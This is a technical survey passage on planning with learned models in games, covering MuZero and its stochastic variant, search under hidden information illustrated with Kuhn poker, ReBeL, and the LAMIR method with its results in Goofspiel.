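MuZero's predecessor, AlphaZero, looked ahead by applying the real rules of Go, chess or shogi. Schrittwieser, Antonoglou and colleagues (2019), in *Mastering Atari, Go, Chess and Shogi by Planning with a Learned Model*, replaced the rules with a neural network that has three parts:

- a representation function, which turns recent observations into a latent state;
- a dynamics function, which takes a latent state and a move and returns the next latent state and a reward;
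- a prediction function, which takes a latent state and returns a policy and a value.

MuZero's network is given a position from a recorded game and the next five moves, and is trained to predict, at each step, the policy that the search found, the final result and any rewards. Unlike Dreamer, MuZero never reconstructs its observations, so the latent state can leave out anything that doesn't affect these three predictions.

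To choose a move in a board game, MuZero runs 800 simulations of Monte Carlo tree search. Each simulation works as follows:

1. From the current position, it repeatedly follows the move with the highest score. The score is the move's average value so far plus a bonus, which is larger for moves that the policy favours and the search has rarely tried.
2. When it reaches a new position, it calls the dynamics and prediction functions once each.
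3. It passes the predicted value back along the path and updates the averages.

Suppose the search has made 100 visits to a position. Move A has an average value of 0.6, a policy probability of 20% and 60 visits. Move B has an average value of 0.5, a policy probability of 50% and 20 visits. Adding the bonuses, about 0.04 for A and 0.30 for B, gives scores of 0.64 and 0.80, so the next simulation tries B. When the search ends, MuZero is more likely to play moves with more visits, and the visit counts become the training target for the policy.

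In a two-player, zero-sum game with alternating turns, the search needs only one more step, which is to flip the sign of the value when the other player is to move, as in *Pseudocode for Stochastic MuZero* (Mononofu, 2022). A position worth 0.3 to one player is worth −0.3 to the other. The search then chooses moves for each side by that side's own value, and its result approaches that of best play by both. Since only one player acts at a time, a model that receives every move is already a joint-action model.

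MuZero matched AlphaZero at chess and shogi and slightly exceeded it at Go. In Go, searching the learned model for 10 seconds per move worked as well as searching with the real rules, although training searches took only about 0.1 seconds. In Atari games, extra search stopped helping at around 100 simulations, and Schrittwieser and colleagues suggest the model may be less accurate for these games.

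### Chance and simultaneous moves

MuZero's dynamics function returns a single next state, so its search can choose the wrong move when the game is random. Suppose a player can stop and take 0.6, or draw a card that is good or bad with equal probability. After seeing the card, the player can fold for 0 or bet, which wins 1 with a good card and loses 1 with a bad one. Sensible players bet only on good cards, so drawing is worth 0.5 and stopping is better. But in their games, drawing and then betting always earned 1. A model that predicts value from the moves alone will learn a value of 1 for that sequence, and a search that relies on the model will draw.

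This is the confounding problem from the example of the two friends, with the card in place of the hidden circumstances. *Causally Correct Partial Models for Reinforcement Learning* (2020) describes the bias in MuZero but reports that MuZero did surprisingly well in random environments. One reason is that the learned policy can make the search less likely to enter the misleading branch.

*Planning in Stochastic Environments with a Learned Model* (2022) introduces Stochastic MuZero, which removes the bias by splitting each transition in two. The player's move leads to an "afterstate", such as a backgammon board after the move but before the next roll. A chance outcome then leads to the next state. During training, an encoder assigns one of 32 codes to what happened next, and the model learns how likely each code is. The search samples codes with these probabilities.

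The model learned to use one chance outcome in Go, where nothing is random, and 21 in backgammon, which is the number of distinct rolls of two dice. It beat GNUbg Grandmaster, a strong backgammon program that examines several million positions per move, with a far smaller search. NashDreamer had more trouble learning how the cards are dealt in Leduc poker, perhaps because the cards, unlike the dice in backgammon, don't decide which moves are legal.

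If the search treats simultaneous moves as turns, the second player can react to a choice it wouldn't see in the real game. *Simultaneous AlphaZero* (Becker and Sunberg, 2025) avoids this by solving a payoff table at every position in the tree, as Shapley's method does. It uses regret matching, in which two players play the table many times. For every action, each player keeps a running total of how much more that action would have earned than the player did, and then chooses actions in proportion to the positive totals. With four actions each and payoffs between −1 and 1, 10,000 rounds are enough to bring the average policies within 0.08 of equilibrium.

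Neural networks supply the values at the edge of the tree and the starting totals. In a pursuit game and a satellite-tracking game, search with these networks generally beat search without them. *Mastering Zero-Shot Interactions in Cooperative and Competitive Simultaneous Games* (2024) similarly solves tables and passes the results up the tree. Becker and Sunberg search with known rules, but a learned joint-action model could supply the transitions instead.

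### A queen in Kuhn poker

Kuhn poker is small enough to show what goes wrong when players have hidden cards. The deck has a jack, a queen and a king. Two players each put a chip in the pot and get one card. Player 1 can bet another chip or pass. If player 1 bets, player 2 either matches the bet (calls) or folds. If player 1 passes, player 2 can also pass, in which case the higher card wins, or bet, in which case player 1 must call or fold.

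*AlphaExploitem* (2026) lists the game's equilibria. In one of them, player 1 always bets with a king, never bets with a queen, and bluffs with a jack a third of the time. When player 1 bets, player 2 always calls with a king, calls with a queen a third of the time, and never calls with a jack. Player 2 wins an average of 1/18 of a chip per hand.

Now suppose player 2 holds the queen and player 1 bets. Folding loses 1, while calling wins 2 against a jack and loses 2 against a king. At equilibrium, a bet is three times as likely to come from a king as from a jack, so calling loses 1 on average, the same as folding. If player 1 always bluffed with a jack, calling would break even, and if player 1 never bluffed, calling would lose 2. The card and the bet are the same each time, so a network that takes only these as input can't give the right value for calling in all three cases.

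One response is to guess the hidden cards and search from there. *MAPLE* (2026) samples possible positions for an AlphaZero-style search and learns which ones fit the observations best. *Scalable Decision Making for Games of Imperfect Information* (2025) trains a network to predict who holds each unseen card in dou dizhu, a three-player Chinese card game.

Even perfect guesses aren't enough. Before the bet, player 2, holding the queen, knows that player 1 is equally likely to hold the jack or the king. If player 2 solves a game with only those two deals, the solution is to call two thirds of the time, twice as often as in the full game's equilibrium. In the reduced game, player 1 effectively knows that player 2 has the queen, so a bluff never faces a king and player 2 has to call more often to discourage it.

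In the real game, player 1 can exploit the extra calls by betting every king and never bluffing. Player 1 then breaks even, which erases player 2's advantage of 1/18. The search therefore has to include all six deals, even those that player 2 can rule out by looking at its own card. Game theorists call this set a public state, which contains every history that fits what an observer without private information would have seen.

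### Why one value per position is not enough

Most games are too long to search to the end, so the search stops at some depth and uses estimated values. Suppose player 1 looks only one move ahead in Kuhn poker and takes the values after a bet from a network trained on equilibrium play. With a jack, bluffing and passing both lose 1 on average, so the search may return "always bluff". But these values are correct only if player 2 calls with a queen a third of the time. If player 1 always bluffed with a jack, player 2 would call with every queen, and player 1 would lose 2 with every jack.

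ReBeL, the algorithm in Bakhtin, Lerer and colleagues, *Combining Deep Reinforcement Learning and Search for Imperfect Information Games*, treats the players' beliefs about each other's hands as part of the position. Its value network receives the public information and the probability of every private hand for each player. If player 1 bluffs more often, these probabilities change, and so does the value. ReBeL provably converges to a Nash equilibrium in any two-player zero-sum game, and it plays two-player Texas hold'em at a superhuman level. Each player in that game has 1,326 possible hands, so the network can take all the probabilities as input. It can't take them all in games where the number of possibilities grows exponentially with every hidden move.

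*Depth Limited Solving for Imperfect Information Games* keeps the beliefs out of the network and gives each stopping point several values, one for each strategy the opponent can choose for the rest of the game. In the Kuhn example, player 2 could choose between "always call with a queen" and "always fold with a queen". After a bet, player 1's jack is worth −2 against a queen under the first strategy and +1 under the second. Constant bluffing now looks bad because player 2 would choose to call. Solving this small game gives the equilibrium again, with player 2 choosing to call a third of the time. A poker program built this way beat two earlier top programs while running on a four-core processor.

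Hidden cards are less of a problem when the opponent's policy is fixed, because the search can then treat them as chance outcomes. Mononofu's pseudocode for Leduc poker uses Stochastic MuZero to learn a best response, while a separate network averages each player's past behaviour. The players follow the averaged policy most of the time. The search itself doesn't look for an equilibrium.

### What LAMIR learns

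ReBeL and the poker program need the rules to build the tree. Kubíček and Lisý's system, LAMIR (Learned Abstract Model for Imperfect-information Reasoning), learns the rules from complete recorded games. As in NashDreamer, training requires both players' private information, but during play each player uses only its own.

A position in LAMIR's model is a pair of vectors, one for each player's information set. The model has three functions:

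- The representation function turns a player's information set into a vector.
- The dynamics function takes both vectors and both actions. It predicts the next two vectors, the reward and whether the game has ended.
- The legal-actions function predicts a player's legal moves from that player's vector.

Kubíček and Lisý train the dynamics function by running it forward from each point of a recorded game to the end. Its predicted vectors must match those the representation function gives for the information sets that actually followed. The search can combine any information set of player 1 with any of player 2, so it can cover a whole public state, not only the players' actual position.

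The difficulty is that public states can be very large. In five-card Goofspiel, the bidding game from the previous section, the largest public state contains 30 information sets per player, but in the largest games that Kubíček and Lisý tried, a public state could contain more than 10¹⁸ positions.

### Grouping information sets

LAMIR therefore allows at most L groups of information sets per player in each public state. One network takes the public state and outputs L groups, each represented by a vector. A second network assigns each real information set to one of these groups. Kubíček and Lisý describe every information set by a list of features, and training moves the groups towards the information sets with the most similar features. They tried three descriptions: the legal moves alone, the legal moves plus RNaD's current policy, and both of these plus the player's past actions.

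Grouping information sets by their legal moves can hide important differences between them. Suppose a player in five-card Goofspiel wins the first round with a 3 and loses the second with a 4. The opponent's second bid must have been the 5. If the player had won with the 4 and lost with the 3, the opponent might still have the 5. The player holds 1, 2 and 5 in both cases, so the grouping puts them together, and the search can no longer use the fact that the opponent's 5 is gone in the first case.

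When the number of groups L exceeded the number of real information sets, several groups could settle on the same set. The dynamics function then sometimes sent these duplicate groups to different continuations, which revealed hidden information to the player. Kubíček and Lisý added noise to the features and a penalty that pushes groups apart when they are too close.

### Solving the small game

At each turn, LAMIR uses the model to build a tree one move deep, then gives each player a choice of ten ways to continue. These are versions of a policy that RNaD learned in the same training run, adjusted in the directions in which that policy changed during training. A value network supplies a payoff for each of the 100 combinations. This is the several-values approach with a learned set of strategies for both players.

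LAMIR solves the tree with 1,000 rounds of counterfactual regret minimisation (CFR), which applies a form of regret matching at every information set. It then samples a move from the policy of the group that contains the player's real information set.

The next turn needs a new search. If that search assumed that the opponent had followed the previous solution, an opponent who had deviated could exploit the player. LAMIR therefore stores the value that the previous solution gave each of the opponent's groups. In the new search, the opponent can either play on or stop and take that value. The player must find a policy that doesn't make playing on more attractive than stopping, so the opponent gains nothing from having deviated.

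The tree has at most L² × (actions per player)² × 100 endpoints at this depth, or 9 million with L = 20 and 15 actions per player. Searching two moves deep would raise the maximum to about 2 billion, so both L and the depth have to stay small.

### What is left of the guarantee

CFR finds a Nash equilibrium of a two-player zero-sum game if the players never forget what they have known. Grouping information sets makes them forget, as in the Goofspiel example. CFR still converges in some games with forgetting, namely those where players lose information only because they forget their own earlier actions. LAMIR's groups meet this condition if the public information after each round depends only on earlier public information and the actions in that round. This is true of Goofspiel, but not of Battleship, Stratego or Dark Chess.

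Even in Goofspiel, the method converges to an equilibrium of the learned, simplified game. Kubíček and Lisý argue that the model becomes nearly exact if the features distinguish all information sets, L is large enough and the networks have enough capacity. They give no bound for a model that is only approximately right or has too few groups, and, as with NashDreamer, the robustness theorem of Subramanian and colleagues doesn't provide one. The ten ways to continue are also a heuristic, and an opponent could have a better strategy that isn't among them.

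Searching again at every turn also relies on the game being zero-sum. In a general-sum game, the solver could return a different equilibrium each time, as at the one-lane bridge, and a player would then combine moves from incompatible policies.

### Results in small and large games

Kubíček and Lisý first tested LAMIR on two games small enough to calculate exactly how much a best response could gain in the real game. These were five-card Goofspiel and Oshi-Zumo, in which players bid coins to push a fighter towards the opponent's edge of the board. They trained each version for 100,000 games with ten random seeds and compared it with the RNaD policy from the same run. This comparison directly tests the search, since both players come from the same training data.

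With enough groups, all three descriptions led to less exploitable play than RNaD. The number needed varied widely. In Oshi-Zumo, the largest public state has 625 information sets per player, but five groups based on legal moves were enough to represent the game without loss. Five-card Goofspiel needed 30 groups to reproduce every information set, and LAMIR still didn't reach an exact equilibrium, mainly because the dynamics function predicted some rewards slightly wrong. When Kubíček and Lisý described information sets in Goofspiel by the RNaD policy alone, searching made play worse than not searching. That policy keeps changing during training, so the groups kept shifting.

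To measure the effect of grouping without a learned model, Kubíček and Lisý grouped the information sets of the real game, solved the smaller game and calculated the solution's exploitability in the original. In six-card Goofspiel, where a public state has up to 168 information sets per player, using more than 20 groups reduced exploitability only slightly. They therefore used 20 groups in the larger games, though that may not be enough there.

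For the larger games, they trained three copies of LAMIR and six of RNaD for 3 million games each. The table gives LAMIR's average win rate against RNaD.

| Groups based on | 10 cards | 13 cards | 15 cards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legal moves | 54.5% | 60.7% | 80.5% |
| RNaD's policy | 61.6% | 58.3% | 61.8% |

LAMIR won more than half of its games in all six comparisons, so searching in a rough model is clearly better than not searching. The reported uncertainty is about 0.3 points, roughly what 100,000 coin flips would give. It reflects the number of matches and is a poor guide to how much results would vary between training runs, since there were only three. The simplest grouping produced both the best and the worst result, and the experiments don't show why. Kubíček and Lisý didn't train opponents to exploit LAMIR in these games.

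SePoT, an earlier method that searches with the real rules and the same kind of values, won only 52% of its games against RNaD in 13-card Goofspiel. Kubíček and Lisý think SePoT hardly ever searched, because it searches only when the public state is small enough. If they are right, a simplified model of the whole public state was more useful than exact rules that the search could rarely apply.

### Chance, more players and known rules

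Like the original MuZero's, LAMIR's dynamics function predicts only one outcome for each pair of actions. Kubíček and Lisý used a version of Goofspiel with no randomness, in which the point cards always appear from highest to lowest. They also tested Leduc poker, but had to use the real rules to deal the cards. In Leduc, five groups per public state were enough to beat RNaD, and six reproduced the game. Three should also be enough, because the suits don't matter, but LAMIR did worse with three, evidently because the clustering didn't treat the two kings as interchangeable.

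NashDreamer's model includes chance events. But combining it with LAMIR's search would require groups that stay meaningful after a random card is dealt, a problem Kubíček and Lisý leave to future work.

*SkyNet* (Haile, 2026) gives up the equilibrium instead. It plays Skyjo, a card game for two to eight players that has random draws and face-down cards and isn't zero-sum. SkyNet adds two outputs to MuZero that predict the winner and the players' ranking, so that the latent state keeps information about hidden cards that affects the result. At its best checkpoint, it won 75.3% of 1,000 games against ordinary MuZero with equal training. It was worse than MuZero early in training, and Haile didn't measure how exploitable it was. The search still uses one value for each position, so the problem with the queen remains.

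Methods that are given the rules have achieved more. Student of Games uses one algorithm for chess, Go, poker and the board game Scotland Yard, where detectives hunt a mostly invisible fugitive. Like ReBeL, it estimates values from beliefs and can guarantee an approximate equilibrium. *General Search Techniques Without Common Knowledge for Imperfect-Information Games* (Zhang and Sandholm, 2026) presents Obscuro, which beat the world's best human players at fog-of-war chess, where players can't see most of the opponent's pieces. Obscuro doesn't search the whole public state. LAMIR would have to reduce such a state to a few groups, and its convergence guarantee doesn't apply to this kind of game.

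A language model might be able to write the missing rules. In Lehrach et al. (2026), *Code World Models for General Game Playing*, a language model turns information about a game into a program, and a conventional planner searches with it. Across ten games, five of them with hidden information, the method matched or beat Gemini 2.5 Pro in nine. A correct program has no prediction errors that build up over a long game, and it can deal random cards. But a wrong rule would be wrong in every simulated game, and the planner could build its strategy around it, as in the risky-move game.
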